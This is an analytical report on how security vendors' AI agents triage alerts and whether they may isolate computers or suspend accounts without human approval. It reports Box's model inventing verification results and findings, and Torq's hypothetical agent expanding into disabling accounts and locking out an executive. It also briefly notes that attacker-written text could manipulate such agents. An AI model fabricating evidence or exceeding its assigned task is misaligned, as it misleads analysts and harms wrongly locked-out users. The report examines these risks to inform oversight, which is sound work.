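Analysts can also change how the agent classifies later emails. When they correct a verdict, they can preview how the agent interprets their reason and then save it as a lesson, which the agent uses as evidence in similar cases. Anyone with the same permissions as the agent can save a lesson, but rejecting one requires a security administrator. The feature doesn't yet exist for identity or cloud alerts, so a SOC can't use it to correct repeated mistakes there.

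Microsoft recommends giving the agent its own identity rather than a user's account. An administrator who chooses this option during set-up sees only roles that include the permissions the agent needs. If a customer connects a user account instead and its sign-in expires, the agent stops until someone renews the sign-in. Microsoft also tells customers to give the people who monitor the agent at least the same permissions as the agent, because otherwise they could not see everything it does.

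The performance figure Microsoft quotes for its phishing agent changed meaning between announcements. In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) wrote that analysts working with the agent caught up to 6.5 times more malicious emails than professional graders did. By March 2026, cristinadagamah (2026), in *Security Copilot in Defender*, wrote that the agent identified 6.5 times more malicious alerts than human analysts working alone. The earlier claim is more cautious because it gives a maximum and includes the analysts' contribution. Neither announcement includes how often the agent labels a harmless email malicious or dismisses a real attack, which a customer would need to know before letting its verdicts trigger any action.

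The Security Analyst Agent works on longer investigations. It searches up to about 100 megabytes of data from Defender and from Sentinel, Microsoft's product for collecting security logs. It tests several explanations and returns ranked findings with the evidence for each. The Dynamic Threat Detection Agent looks for attacks that the usual detection rules missed and creates an alert when it finds one. Its alerts include suggested remediation steps, but Microsoft does not describe the agent carrying them out.

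A customer could still give these agents containment authority by setting up a Defender playbook that acts on their verdicts. For example, a playbook could isolate a device whenever the triage agent applies its "True Positive" label. A playbook that starts on every new alert could give the Dynamic Threat Detection Agent the same authority. Microsoft's pages on the agents do not describe such a set-up. The limits in the table do not apply to agents that partner companies sell through Microsoft's Security Store.

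### Attack disruption and vulnerability shielding

Defender's automatic attack disruption isolates devices and disables accounts during an attack. It dates from 2023, before the Security Copilot agents, and works separately from them. In November 2026, Microsoft reported in *defender news* that the feature disrupted about 68,000 attacks a month and stopped ransomware in an average of 30 seconds.

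Microsoft has since extended attack disruption to systems that the attacker has not reached. Predictive shielding, announced in November 2025, starts once Defender has contained a compromised device or account. Microsoft says it predicts the attacker's most likely next steps, sometimes narrowing tens of thousands of possible paths to a few. Defender then hardens the systems along those paths, for example by stopping the attacker from restarting a computer in Windows' safe mode.

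Vulnerability shielding followed as a preview in November 2026. It protects systems with a known software flaw until the organisation installs the patch. Microsoft justifies it by saying that 38% of critical flaws from its monthly patch releases stay unpatched for more than five days, while an attacker can build a working exploit within hours. A shield can limit which machines may connect to the vulnerable system, close particular routes to it or tighten permissions.

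Shielding works differently before an attack and during one. Before an attack, Microsoft's Risk Reduction Agent draws up a plan, which may combine patches with shields, and simulates each shield against 90 days of the organisation's real activity. The preview version offers shields only for flaws that let an attacker run code on a server remotely. A person sees the expected effect and must approve the plan before anything happens, so the agent has no containment authority.

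When attack disruption identifies an ongoing attack, Defender automatically applies shields that restrict access to other vulnerable systems the attacker could use next. This mode is on by default. Microsoft calls the feature "AI-based" and writes that it "reasons over" threat intelligence and each customer's environment, but does not say whether it uses a language model. The wording suggests that it does, but could also refer to the detection models behind attack disruption, which are not agents. Shielding during attacks is automated containment, but it does not count as a case of an agent with containment authority.

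It still deserves a customer's attention because it can restrict healthy servers. Defender compares a planned restriction with the usual traffic and tries to preserve established connections. A connection that a business uses once a year, such as one for closing its accounts, might not look established. Microsoft describes the 90-day simulation only for plans that a person approves, so shields applied during an attack may not go through the same test.

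Defender lists each active shield with the flaw it covers, the affected devices and the reason for the shield. Customers can exempt devices and applications, remove a shield with one click or turn the feature off. Microsoft switched the feature on for them, so exemptions are best set before the first attack.

### Google's planned response agent and what followed

Google's original plan went further than Microsoft's triage agents. *The dawn of agentic AI in security operations* (Chakravarty and Ganti, 2025) described a SOC in which connected agents would divide the work. An investigation function would determine how to respond, and a response function would fix the problem, for example by isolating an endpoint, through hundreds of integrations with other products. The post gave preview dates only for an alert triage agent and a malware analysis agent.

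Google Cloud's *Announcing new capabilities for enabling defenders and securing AI innovation* introduced the triage agent first, in preview in 2025. The agent recommended next steps with each verdict. A public preview followed that November, and by June 2026 the agent was generally available as the Triage and Investigation Agent, according to *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* (Ramsey and Chakravarty, 2026).

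Agentic automation, which Google Cloud announced in preview in March 2026, is the closest feature to the planned response function. It puts the agent inside a playbook and uses the agent's verdict as a playbook trigger. Google Cloud's *Google SecOps Q1 2026 feature roundup* (2026) mentions remediation and closing alerts as steps that can follow. The language model has no role after it returns its verdict and confidence.

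Ramsey and Chakravarty report that the triage agent had investigated over 5 million alerts by June 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) had already reported more than 5 million in April, as a total for the previous year, so the number is a rounded minimum and is of little use for measuring growth. It counts investigations, and Google has not said how many of them led to an isolated computer or a blocked user, so it is not evidence that agents contain attacks at that scale.

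Google says the agent cuts a typical manual analysis from 30 minutes to 60 seconds, a comparison repeated in TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*. But Google's own guide for analysts lists the manual work as taking 15 to 20 minutes. According to Google Cloud, automatic investigations start five minutes after the alert by default, so that late events can arrive. The 60 seconds doesn't include this wait, so an average verdict would come about six minutes after the alert. Some investigations run for up to 20 minutes.

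Six minutes is well under the average breakout time of 29 minutes reported by CrowdStrike, but nearly three times the 128 seconds that Microsoft's attack disruption took at QNET. Google's playbook documentation omits the five-minute wait, so a customer who wants fast isolation should time the whole sequence in a test.

### One alert in Google's design

Google Cloud gives the example of a critical alert for suspicious PowerShell execution. PowerShell is a Windows tool that administrators use to run scripts, and attackers use it because it is already on the computer. Suppose a document on an employee's laptop started PowerShell, which then contacted an unfamiliar domain. The customer has attached a playbook with an agent step to such alerts.

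1. The playbook reaches the agent step. If its author set the step to "Automatic", the agent starts. If the author chose "Manual", an analyst has to start the agent from the case.
2. The agent makes a quick assessment and would stop here if the alert were plainly low-risk. In this case it continues. It explains the command line, checks the domain against threat intelligence, looks up when the organisation first saw that domain, and reconstructs the chain from the document to PowerShell.
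3. The agent returns "True Positive" with high confidence. The playbook, which has been waiting, now continues.
4. A condition reads the verdict and sends the playbook down the branch that leads to isolation.
5. **An analyst can be required here.** If the author placed a manual approval step before the isolation, the playbook waits until someone has reviewed the proposed action. Without that step, it goes straight on.
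6. The playbook runs "Isolate Host" through the customer's connected security tool, and the laptop goes offline.

Google's guide says the analyst who opens this case will find the isolation "pending approval or completed", and tells the analyst to review the agent's findings and the state of the isolation immediately. If approval is pending, the employee's laptop still works and the analyst decides whether to cut it off. Once the isolation is completed, the analyst can only correct a decision that has already taken effect. Which of these happens depends on whether the playbook includes an approval step, and the agent has containment authority only if it doesn't.

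#### Branches for doubtful verdicts

Whoever writes the playbook also decides how confident the agent must be before the playbook acts. In Google Cloud's sample logic, the playbook closes a false positive only if the agent's confidence is high, and sends doubtful ones to an analyst. For true positives, it goes on to steps such as "Isolate Host" or "Block User" at any level of confidence. A customer who copied the sample would therefore require high confidence to close an alert, but not to disconnect an employee's computer from the network.

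There may be a good reason for this, since leaving a real attack alone can do more harm than briefly isolating a machine by mistake. That reason is weaker for a server that a whole department depends on. To treat the two cases differently, an author needs to add a confidence test and a check on the kind of machine to the true-positive branch.

The documentation's example playbook, which isolates a host on a "Malicious" verdict and flags it on a "Suspicious" one, does not work with the triage agent because the agent returns neither word. A playbook that uses this agent has to identify uncertain verdicts by their confidence level instead.

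#### Missing verdicts and unanswered questions

The agent does not reach a verdict on every alert. It automatically investigates only those from supported log sources, up to a limit. According to Google's guide in April 2026, each customer could run around ten investigations an hour, for example five automatic and five started by analysts. Five automatic investigations an hour would be 120 a day, a small share for the teams that reported more than 4,400 daily alerts, though Google may have raised the limit since. Alerts above the limit are not queued, so an analyst has to handle them.

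A playbook's author can choose whether the playbook stops when an agent step fails or skips to the next step. If it stops, the computer stays connected and the rest of the response is left undone. Skipping lets the playbook continue, but without the verdict that its next condition needs. The safest design skips the failed step and sends any case with an empty verdict to an analyst, which requires a branch that Google's sample logic doesn't include.

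Besides approval steps, Google's playbooks can pause to ask an analyst a multiple-choice question, and the analyst may not answer in time. Google Cloud's *Google Security Operations SOAR release notes* record a May 2026 change that lets whoever builds the playbook choose what happens then. The playbook can follow one of the existing answers or a separate branch for timeouts. If the question is whether to isolate a computer, the playbook can be set to isolate it when nobody responds. That may be right for a laptop at three in the morning, but someone should choose it deliberately and record the choice. The entry covers questions and does not mention approval steps, so a customer should test what happens when an approval request goes unanswered.

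Since January 2026, analysts have been able to terminate a running playbook from the case screen. Google added this feature to end loops that repeat too often, and does not mention undoing earlier steps in the release note. An analyst who terminates the playbook after step 6 should therefore check whether the laptop is isolated, and release it separately if the isolation was a mistake.

A reviewer needs both the agent's investigation and the playbook's record of the action to reconstruct the case later. Google keeps the agent's steps in an investigation timeline. Its audit log records that an investigation was triggered or opened, but only if an administrator has first switched on a setting.

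### Changes since June 2026

Google's SOAR release notes up to 12 July 2026 contain no entry moving agentic automation out of preview. The Google Cloud release notes for the wider product include an 18 August entry on the Detection Engineering Agent, which assesses how well a customer's rules cover known threats and writes new rules. That agent can increase the number of alerts that start a playbook, but it does not contain attacks itself.

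Two reports from November show Google describing more autonomy, but they don't establish who approves which actions. *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (Pogorelec, 2026) relays the company's statement that automated threat hunts reconstruct process trees and "isolate threats in real time". "Isolate" could mean cutting a computer off the network or only separating the malicious activity from the rest of the data, so the statement is too vague to count as evidence of authority to contain attacks.

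According to the same article, new controls for CodeMender, an agent that finds and fixes software flaws, add human checks when it writes files locally or executes commands. Google has published no comparable rule on which containment actions involve a person.

Chris Betz, Google Cloud's chief information security officer, told Zorz (2026), in *Google Cloud CISO talks agentic AI security*, that a human should be able to understand any defensive decision in 60 seconds and reverse it in 30. He also counted the old practice of approving every defensive action among the industry's failed assumptions. His test is useful because a SOC can apply it to each action separately. Removing an address from a blocklist would probably pass, but releasing a computer stuck in isolation would fail.

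### What Google has not published

Google evaluates the triage agent by "verdict alignment". According to Google Cloud's *Be one step ahead*, the company compares the agent's verdicts with those of product users and experts from Mandiant (Google's incident-response business) on the same alerts. CrowdStrike's agreement rate is the same kind of measure, but CrowdStrike publishes its figure. Ramsey and Chakravarty's statement of June 2026 gives no error rates, and Google had not published how often the agent called a harmless alert a true positive.

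Customers can collect part of the evidence themselves. Google Cloud's *Monitor alerts on the Triage Agent dashboard* describes charts that show which alerts the agent investigated and which verdicts it reached. To find the wrong verdicts, the SOC has to compare the verdicts with its analysts' final decisions. It can run the agent in a playbook that only records the verdict, and make this comparison before connecting any containment step.

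Google had also not published its criteria for requiring approval. Ramsey and Chakravarty write that analysts keep "absolute control of critical, high-impact actions", but they do not list those actions or explain what makes one critical. The documentation says only that playbooks "can include" approval steps for sensitive actions, so analysts have this control only if the customer adds those steps. If the customer forgets, a playbook that isolates computers will do so on the agent's judgment alone. Palo Alto Networks, by contrast, marks isolation as sensitive by default, though someone can remove the mark.

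## Managed services and startups whose agents execute containment

An organisation that runs its own SOC decides whether an agent may isolate a computer or suspend an account. Many organisations instead buy managed detection and response (MDR), in which an outside provider detects and contains attacks on their systems. These customers have often agreed in advance that the provider may act, so the provider decides whether an analyst or an agent handles a case. Two providers, Blackpoint Cyber and Pondurance, announced in 2026 that their agents contain attacks on accounts without waiting for anyone's approval. Startups that sell software to SOCs mostly let the customer decide whether an agent may act.

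### What MDR customers agree to in advance

The security company Sophos puts the choice in its contract. Under Sophos' *Managed Detection and Response and Managed Detection and Response Plus*, which the company revised in October 2026, each customer picks a mode when it joins:

- Authorize: Sophos contains threats and notifies the customer afterwards.
- Collaborate: Sophos investigates but contains nothing until the customer consents in writing.
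- Collaborate then Authorize: Sophos asks first, but may act if none of the customer's contacts acknowledges its attempts to reach them.
- Notify Only: Sophos gives advice and the customer acts on it.

The contract defines a response action as one that Sophos performs "manually or through Sophos's automated systems". A customer in Authorize mode has therefore approved isolation by either software or an analyst, and no mode distinguishes between the two. The contract does not specify what the automated systems are, so it shows what customers permit but not what agents do. The "Collaborate then Authorize" mode also specifies what happens when the approver is unavailable. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks do not document this for their own approval gates.

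The permission lets Sophos isolate computers that run its own software, end processes on them, log users off and disable their accounts. On computers protected by another company's software, Sophos can only isolate the machine and release it from isolation. Sophos may add to the list of actions at its sole discretion, so a customer who chose Authorize two years ago may have authorised actions that were not on the list then.

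Customers also need to know how they will hear about an action. In a critical case, such as spreading ransomware, Sophos phones to confirm what it has done. After containing a high-severity threat, such as a compromised account, it sends only a case update, so an employee whose account was wrongly suspended may call the help desk before anyone there has read the update.

Asking for consent first delays containment. Sophos customers agree to try to answer within 60 minutes in serious cases, but an intruder can do a lot in that time. Customers accept that changes they authorise may interrupt their systems, and Sophos accepts no liability if an attack gets worse because the customer refused a change.

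Trend Micro also lets customers automatically approve its MDR team's requests for certain actions, including blocking a file, web address or domain. When this setting is on, nobody at the customer sees the request before the action.

Blackpoint Cyber's *Standard Services Agreement* gives the provider more freedom, allowing it to modify or expand its services in its sole discretion at no additional cost to the customer. When Blackpoint released its agent, it included it in every tier of its identity service free of charge. The company could apparently do this without new signatures from customers, unless a customer's order form ruled it out. Blackpoint's launch material mentions no setting that makes the agent wait for the customer's approval.

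Blackpoint Cyber sells through managed service providers (MSPs), firms that run IT for other organisations, so an organisation whose staff get locked out may have no direct contract with Blackpoint. An older version of Blackpoint's partner terms required MSPs to have their customers authorise Blackpoint's access to the network and release Blackpoint from all liability for the service. Anyone who buys IT support from an MSP has reason to ask which security provider can suspend accounts on the MSP's behalf, and whether that provider uses an agent to do it.

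### Blackpoint's agent for compromised accounts

Blackpoint released its AI SOC Agent for Identity Threat Detection and Response on 8 July 2026. The agent contains attacks that use stolen credentials to sign in. In its press release, Blackpoint Cyber (2026) called it the first generally available autonomous response capability. In *The Clock Is Ticking*, a blog post from the same day, Blackpoint Cyber claims only that it is the company's first such capability. The narrower claim is safer, because Pondurance had announced a similar service in the spring.

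The agent can act only on Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts. Blackpoint also monitors Cisco Duo, a product that verifies sign-ins, but its analysts handle the threats there. The agent does not isolate computers either. According to Blackpoint Cyber's *AI SOC That Acts in Seconds*, the company is still validating automatic containment for them.

A machine-learning filter first separates likely threats from noise. The agent then looks for known attack patterns, such as a suspicious login or inbox rule, and scores its confidence. If the score reaches a threshold set by Blackpoint's analysts, the agent suspends the account, forces a password reset, ends the open sessions and logs its reasoning. Everything else goes to an analyst, along with the agent's reasoning. The analysts also define which actions the agent may take and under what conditions.

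Blackpoint Cyber's product page *Attackers Move in Seconds Defenses Often Take Hours* describes the automatic cases as having "no ticket, no approval queue". The page also uses the phrase "human-in-the-loop", but the analysts learn of the action and review it afterwards, and are available by phone. Blackpoint does not state that an analyst checks every action.

As Blackpoint describes it, the agent takes all three actions or none. If it misjudged the accounts clerk's login, she would lose her sessions, password and account together. A high threshold therefore makes more sense here than for an agent that could start by just ending her sessions.

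#### What happens in 21 seconds

Blackpoint advertises an average containment time of under two minutes and a best time of 21 seconds. Its product page illustrates the faster figure with a login from an unapproved country:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:09:00 | The agent detects the login |
| 12:09:04 | The agent's confidence reaches the threshold |
| 12:09:11 | The agent suspends the account |
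| 12:09:18 | The agent has ended the sessions and forced a password reset |
| 12:09:21 | The agent notifies the analysts and logs a summary |

In Blackpoint's demonstration, which uses an invented user, the account is closed to new sign-ins after 11 seconds, and the last three seconds are for paperwork. Another screen shows the analysis finished at 12:09, an escalation at 12:11 and the case resolved at 12:12. Blackpoint doesn't explain how the two timelines relate.

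The timing also seems to end when the agent has sent its commands. The intruder's access token may still be valid then, and Blackpoint does not describe a check that the intruder has gone. The demonstration also includes a warning that if an organisation copies accounts from its own servers to the cloud, the next synchronisation can re-enable an account that someone has disabled only in the cloud. Blackpoint tells the customer to disable the original account too, so containment may depend on somebody at the customer reading the message in time.

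Blackpoint's two-minute average comes from its own operations data for 2026, and the company does not publish the number of cases or how much the times varied. It also reports, as an early result, that AI cut "containment processing time" by 98%. If that cut brought the average down to two minutes, containment would previously have taken 100 minutes, but Blackpoint does not give an earlier figure or define processing time.

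#### Whether a language model makes the decision

Blackpoint describes a machine-learning filter and a proprietary model that it trained on its analysts' past decisions, but nothing it has published shows that a language model decides to suspend an account. The company mentions large language models once in its press release, in a general remark that attackers and defenders use the same ones.

Blackpoint Cyber's *Detection Summaries* (2026) introduced AI that turns analysts' notes and alert data into plain explanations for customers, a typical job for a language model. The feature explains containment after the fact and has no part in choosing it. A language model may also write the reasoning that the AI SOC Agent logs, but ordinary software could do so by filling in a template with the signals behind a score.

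The Blackpoint case is therefore good evidence that a provider lets automated software suspend customers' accounts without human approval, but weak evidence that a language-model agent has that authority. A buyer can find out whether one does by asking which component produces the confidence score and whether it reads free text. Attackers can write the text in an email or an inbox rule, so a language model that reads it may be open to manipulation in ways that a model scoring login times and locations is not.

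#### Training data and missing error rates

Blackpoint gave two different descriptions of the agent's training data on launch day. According to its blog post, the agent learned from millions of protected accounts and thousands of real breaches. Its press release gave nearly a million accounts and hundreds of breaches. Lagonsin (2026) reported the press release figures in *Blackpoint launches AI tool to halt identity attacks*. Blackpoint's AI SOC page also gives close to a million accounts, so the lower account figure has more support.

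Neither version helps a customer estimate how often the agent is wrong. Before Blackpoint let the agent act, it used shadow running, in which the agent made recommendations on live cases and Blackpoint compared them with its analysts' decisions. Blackpoint writes that the agent reached "documented alignment" with the analysts on every class of threat the agent now handles, but it has not published the rate of agreement or the number of cases.

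The announcement also gives no rate of wrongful containment, and at Blackpoint's scale even a low rate would affect many people. In 2025, before the agent's release, Blackpoint disrupted a compromised cloud account every 18 minutes on average, or about 29,000 in the year. If an agent suspended that many accounts a year and 1% of the suspensions were mistaken, it would lock out about 290 legitimate users.

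A customer who suspects a mistake contacts Blackpoint, and an analyst re-enables the account. The team then reviews what triggered the action and adjusts the model. This works when the user notices the mistake, but if the agent wrongly suspends the account of an employee who is on leave, and nobody complains or reviews the case, the team may never find out. Blackpoint retrains the model on its analysts' decisions, and when the agent suspends an account on its own, there is no such decision unless an analyst reviews the case. Checking a random sample of automatic suspensions would catch some of these mistakes and provide decisions for retraining. Customers can ask whether Blackpoint does this.

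### Pondurance's Kanati

Pondurance provides managed detection and response (MDR) mainly to mid-sized organisations. In March 2026, it launched Kanati, which it describes as a coordinated system of AI agents (Pondurance, 2026). Kanati acts by itself on high-confidence alerts and passes other real threats to analysts. The company then announced MDR Essentials, a service due to be available by 30 April. For this service, it configures Kanati to work autonomously from detection to containment.

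Kanati's published actions differ from Blackpoint's. According to Pondurance, when Kanati identifies a compromised account with high confidence, it can automatically:

- end all of the user's sessions in Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace
- cancel refresh tokens and the tokens that let outside applications use the account
- make the user enrol again in multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code on a phone
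- restrict or suspend the account until an analyst has reviewed the case

Cancelling application tokens and forcing a new enrolment can block access that may survive a password reset, such as through a malicious application the intruder has connected to the account or a phone they have registered as the second proof of identity. The new enrolment should come after the password reset, because an intruder who still knows the password could try to enrol before the user does. Pondurance says Kanati can also reset passwords, but does not give the order of the steps.

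A forced enrolment also leaves a legitimate user with more to fix, because she has to set up her phone again, perhaps with the help desk's assistance. This may be why Pondurance limits that step to cases "where policy permits". It reserves suspension for "elevated-risk scenarios", which it does not define, and an analyst reviews the case while the user is locked out.

It is less clear whether Kanati can isolate computers. Pondurance mentions host isolation once, in a passage about notifying customers, but leaves it out of the list of automatic actions. MDR Essentials works with endpoint software from CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Microsoft, all of which can isolate a computer, so buyers have reason to ask Pondurance whether Kanati can use that feature.

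The evidence for a language model is stronger for Pondurance than for Blackpoint. Pondurance built Kanati on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that provides language models and other AI models. The company's *Meet Kanati* describes agents that investigate an alert in several rounds, which is consistent with how language-model agents work. But Pondurance doesn't name the model or the component that decides to end a session. Kanati is probably a language-model agent with containment authority, and a statement from the company about that component would confirm this or rule it out.

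Pondurance made Kanati part of the service for all its MDR customers. A customer whose regulators restrict the use of AI can opt out by email, by phone or with a support ticket. Pondurance does not describe a setting in which Kanati investigates but leaves containment to people. The service promptly notifies customers of each containment action by phone, email, messaging or ticket, with a plain-language summary and the next steps.

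Two of Pondurance's performance figures changed meaning between announcements. At Kanati's launch, the 90% improvement was in the speed of threat analysis, but the MDR Essentials release applied it to the time from detection to containment. An 80% reduction in false-positive tickets also became an 80% reduction in false positives. A SOC can cut tickets by closing harmless alerts before anyone sees them, so the drop in tickets is a poor measure of how often it suspends the wrong person.

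### CrowdStrike's Falcon Complete

CrowdStrike gives agents a more limited role in Falcon Complete, its MDR service. CrowdStrike (2026) announced "agentic MDR" on 24 March 2026, but the automatic containment it describes comes from fixed playbooks that its analysts write for known threats. The 2026 data sheet *Falcon Complete* lists isolating hosts and ending malicious processes as examples.

CrowdStrike's agents investigate an intrusion by sorting new alerts, examining computers, checking accounts for signs of compromise and looking for movement between machines, all at the same time. Analysts use the results to establish how far the attack has spread and then contain it. Analysts also decide where automation applies and keep authority over novel or high-impact threats.

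This division limits the harm from a model's mistake, because an agent that misreads an unfamiliar attack gives bad advice to an analyst, who can catch it. CrowdStrike does not say whether an agent's verdict can be one of the conditions that start a playbook, so Falcon Complete customers have to ask. If it can, the agent has containment authority over known threats through a playbook trigger, as the agent in a Google customer's playbook does. In the software it sells to organisations with their own SOC, by contrast, CrowdStrike lets customers set the level of autonomy for each workflow.

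CrowdStrike's *Agentic MDR that stops breaches* also says that experts validate decisions and remediation in real time. A playbook that runs instantly leaves no time for experts to approve its actions beforehand, so they must validate either the playbook when they write it or the result afterwards. Either could be sound practice.

Critical Start, another MDR provider, limits its Response Agent to predetermined containment actions, according to the company's *We Built the Foundation First. That’s the Whole Story*. The agent reaches security tools through an automation layer, and a person must authorise sensitive actions. What the agent can do alone therefore depends on whether Critical Start counts actions such as suspending an account as sensitive.

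#### What the one-minute median includes

CrowdStrike advertises a median time to contain of one minute for Falcon Complete, measured from the first detection of a threat until containment controls prevent further malicious activity on an endpoint. The figure combines automated containment, blocking by the Falcon platform itself and work by analysts, so it does not measure the speed of an agent. It also does not cover account suspensions.

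A median containment time can also be short even when many cases are slow. Suppose playbooks contain 60 of 100 threats in one minute each, and analysts need an hour for each of the other 40. The median is then one minute, but the mean is almost 25. The 40 slow cases would probably include the novel attacks that do the most damage. CrowdStrike does not publish separate times for automatic and manual containment, and its count of 2.7 million detections remediated each month also combines the two.

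At the March launch, CrowdStrike was evaluating Nvidia reasoning models and reported that they made investigations up to five times faster in internal tests. That figure compares the agents' average investigation time, 8.5 minutes, with the longest human investigation, 48 minutes. CrowdStrike also claimed more than three times higher triage accuracy, but its footnote describes how many alerts the model classified as harmless with high confidence, which doesn't show whether those classifications were correct.

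#### Comparing the published times

Buyers will see these figures side by side in sales material, although the providers measure different things.

| Provider | Published time | Start and end of the measurement | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackpoint Cyber | Under 2 minutes on average, 21 seconds at best | In the demonstration, from detection to notifying analysts | Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts |
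| Pondurance | Under 1 second | Unspecified; probably starts after the investigation | High-confidence threats |
| CrowdStrike | 1 minute (median) | From first detection to working containment | Endpoints |
| Sophos | Within 60 minutes in 90% of cases | From an employee's high or critical rating to a call to the customer or the start of a response action | Serious cases of MDR Plus customers |

Pondurance's figure cannot include the investigation, because the company says investigations take just under two minutes on average. Kanati may be about as fast as Blackpoint's agent from alert to containment.

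Sophos' time is longer than the others', but it is a contractual commitment. If Sophos misses the monthly target more than three times in twelve months, the customer can claim a credit of 5% of the previous billing cycle's fees, up to $5,000. But Sophos can meet the target with a phone call while the intruder is still active. A customer who wants a containment guarantee would need one that measures the time until the account or computer is cut off.

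### Startups that leave the switch with the customer

Unlike MDR providers, startups that sell agents to SOCs have no prior permission to act on a customer's systems, so the customer has to connect the tools, grant the rights and choose which actions the agent may take. Dropzone AI documents this setup in the most detail.

#### Dropzone AI

Dropzone AI's agent investigates alerts, and an add-on called Remediator lets it propose containment. According to the company's *Remediator Integrations*, customers enable or disable each containment action separately for each connected product. For example, a customer could let the agent propose ending sessions in Google Workspace but not suspending users there.

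When Dropzone AI's agent finishes an investigation, it lists suggested actions, such as "Suspend User", and their targets. Analysts can add others, including "Contain Device". Dropzone AI heads its page "Remediator + Automatic Containment", but Remediator only recommends actions until a person clicks "Run", and then carries them out automatically. One click suspends the user in every connected product, unless the analyst first excludes some of them.

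Analysts can retry failed actions and undo some successful ones. When a customer saves the configuration, Dropzone AI tests only whether it can read from the connected product, because testing its permission to make changes could disrupt live systems. A missing permission may therefore be discovered only when an analyst clicks "Run" during an attack. Suspending and restoring a test account beforehand would reveal the problem.

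Dropzone AI's *Response Actions and Automations* describes Python scripts that run automatically when an investigation completes, which customers can use for containment without a click. Only administrators can create the scripts. More than 50 events can start one, including an investigation ending with a particular status, and Dropzone AI lists triggering remediation workflows as a common use.

If an administrator writes a script that suspends the user whenever the agent concludes that an identity alert is malicious, the agent's verdict triggers the suspension through a playbook, without anyone clicking "Run". An auditor who checked only the Remediator settings would wrongly conclude that a person approves every suspension. The auditor could find the automatic suspensions on the Response Action page, which lists the configured scripts and logs their runs.

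The scripts run in an isolated container, but they can still act on the customer's other systems with any access key the administrator has stored for them. A script that only needs to end sessions should have a key that can do nothing else. Its author should also prepare a way to reverse each action rather than rely on Remediator's undo button, which is for actions that analysts run in Remediator.

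#### Torq

Torq sells software that automates work across security tools, and its agents can contain attacks with or without a person's approval. When the company introduced its agent Socrates in August 2023, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that critical actions, such as quarantining an executive's laptop or blocking part of a network, required human approval.

Torq now offers more autonomy. According to Torq's *AI Agents for the SOC*, Socrates coordinates response actions across a customer's security tools autonomously or after a person confirms them. Torq's *Collaborative Multi-Agent Framework for Security Operations* describes a separate Remediation Agent that acts "completely autonomously" or escalates critical cases to a person.

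In the 2023 description, the need for approval depended on the action and its target, which an administrator can write down as a rule. The newer description has the agent "intelligently escalating" critical cases, which suggests that software judges what is critical. If so, an agent that misclassifies a server as unimportant would also fail to ask for approval before isolating it. Buyers have reason to check whether they can set the list of actions that need approval themselves, and whether the agent can override it.

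Torq's *Agentic AI Security Guardrails* warns customers about agents that go beyond their intended task. In its hypothetical scenario, an organisation deploys an agent to sort phishing reports, and the agent's logic gradually expands to disabling accounts. Nobody notices until the agent locks an executive out during a board presentation. The scenario shows why the permissions of the account an agent uses matter more than the task it was given. An agent that sorts phishing reports doesn't need permission to disable accounts, and without that permission a change in its logic cannot lock anyone out.

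## What security teams report about letting agents act

Elastic and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of how agents investigate alerts in their own SOCs, but neither company describes agents containing attacks. Box, a cloud storage company, and the provider Blackpoint Cyber say their agents do contain attacks, but neither reports how many times an agent has done so or how often it was wrong. Two engineers, one from Exeter Finance and one from Tyson Foods, have explained why their teams don't let an agent change anything without a person's approval.

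### Teams whose agents carry out containment

Box's *Big Security Bet #1*, written for 2026, describes an agent that defends the company's own systems. The agent runs predefined runbooks (written response procedures) for about 38% of incoming events, which Box calls routine and lower-risk. For these events, it "executes containment or investigative steps", applies policy, and escalates the event or recommends closing it.

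Because of the "or", this description would also fit an agent that only looked things up. Box adds that a human is always in the loop and reviews the agent's conclusions instead of piecing together logs. It does not say whether that review comes before or after containment, so it is unclear whether the agent has the authority to contain attacks. Box also doesn't name the actions the runbooks allow.

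Box gives more detail about its model's mistakes, most of which concern email. When the records that help verify an email's sender were incomplete, the model sometimes invented the missing results. It also made up findings to fill required fields, labelled harmless addresses suspicious, and gave confident verdicts on thin evidence. Format checks did not catch the invented material because the answers containing it were correctly formatted. Box rewrote the instructions to impose a fixed order of checks, require evidence before any conclusion, and forbid inferences beyond the email's headers. It gives no error rate from before or after the change. A team that plans to trigger containment from a confidence score should test its agent on alerts with missing data, because Box's model gave confident but wrong answers in those cases.

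Blackpoint Cyber's agent ran in shadow mode for a period and now suspends accounts without waiting for approval. Gagan Singh, the chief executive, said in *Blackpoint Cyber CEO Says New AI SOC Agent Marks Next Evolution* (Fairfield, 2026) that time to containment was the only performance measure that ultimately mattered to him. That measure doesn't account for mistaken suspensions, so a customer should also ask what share of suspensions analysts later reversed.

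Two managed service providers that use Blackpoint for their clients commented on the day of the launch. Joe Ussia of Infinite IT Solutions told Fairfield he was glad Blackpoint was getting ahead and that every such product should have the capability built in. Sean Furman of STF Consulting said in a quote published by Blackpoint Cyber that the company's combination of AI and analysts gave his firm confidence. Furman was describing five years with Blackpoint's SOC, but the agent had only just become generally available. Neither man describes the agent containing an attack, so their comments provide little evidence of how well it works.

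The security provider UnderDefense (2026) describes an agent that asks the affected employee on Slack, Teams or by text message whether she ran a particular command from, say, a coffee shop in Lisbon. If she says no, containment begins, and if she says yes, the alert closes with a note. UnderDefense credits this with removing roughly 40% of escalations in its customers' environments. The employee supplies a fact that no log contains, which makes wrongful containment less likely. But an intruder who has taken over her Slack account could answer yes, so the agent should ask through a channel that the suspicious login could not have reached.

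### One alert at Elastic

The most detailed account comes from Elastic, which sells search and security software and runs new versions first in its own security operations centre (SOC). The company has thousands of laptops, servers and cloud workloads, and its SOC triages tens of thousands of alerts a month. Elastic gives a sample verdict about an unauthorised role (a set of permissions) that someone created in a cloud account from an outside address.

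A fixed workflow receives the alert and runs up to 16 database queries to check whether the address belongs to the company. One query looks for a low-risk sign-in from the same address in the past 24 hours. If it finds one, the workflow closes the alert without using a language model. This process takes little compute and is repeatable, but an intruder working through an employee's laptop might share the employee's address and pass the check.

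No query matches in the sample case, so the workflow collects background from more than 20 sources. This background includes the owner of the cloud account, the user's job and recent login locations, other alerts from the past 72 hours, and the outcomes of similar cases. A triage agent reads it and returns a verdict with high or low confidence. The workflow closes the alert if the agent is highly confident that the alert is a false positive, and otherwise opens a case.

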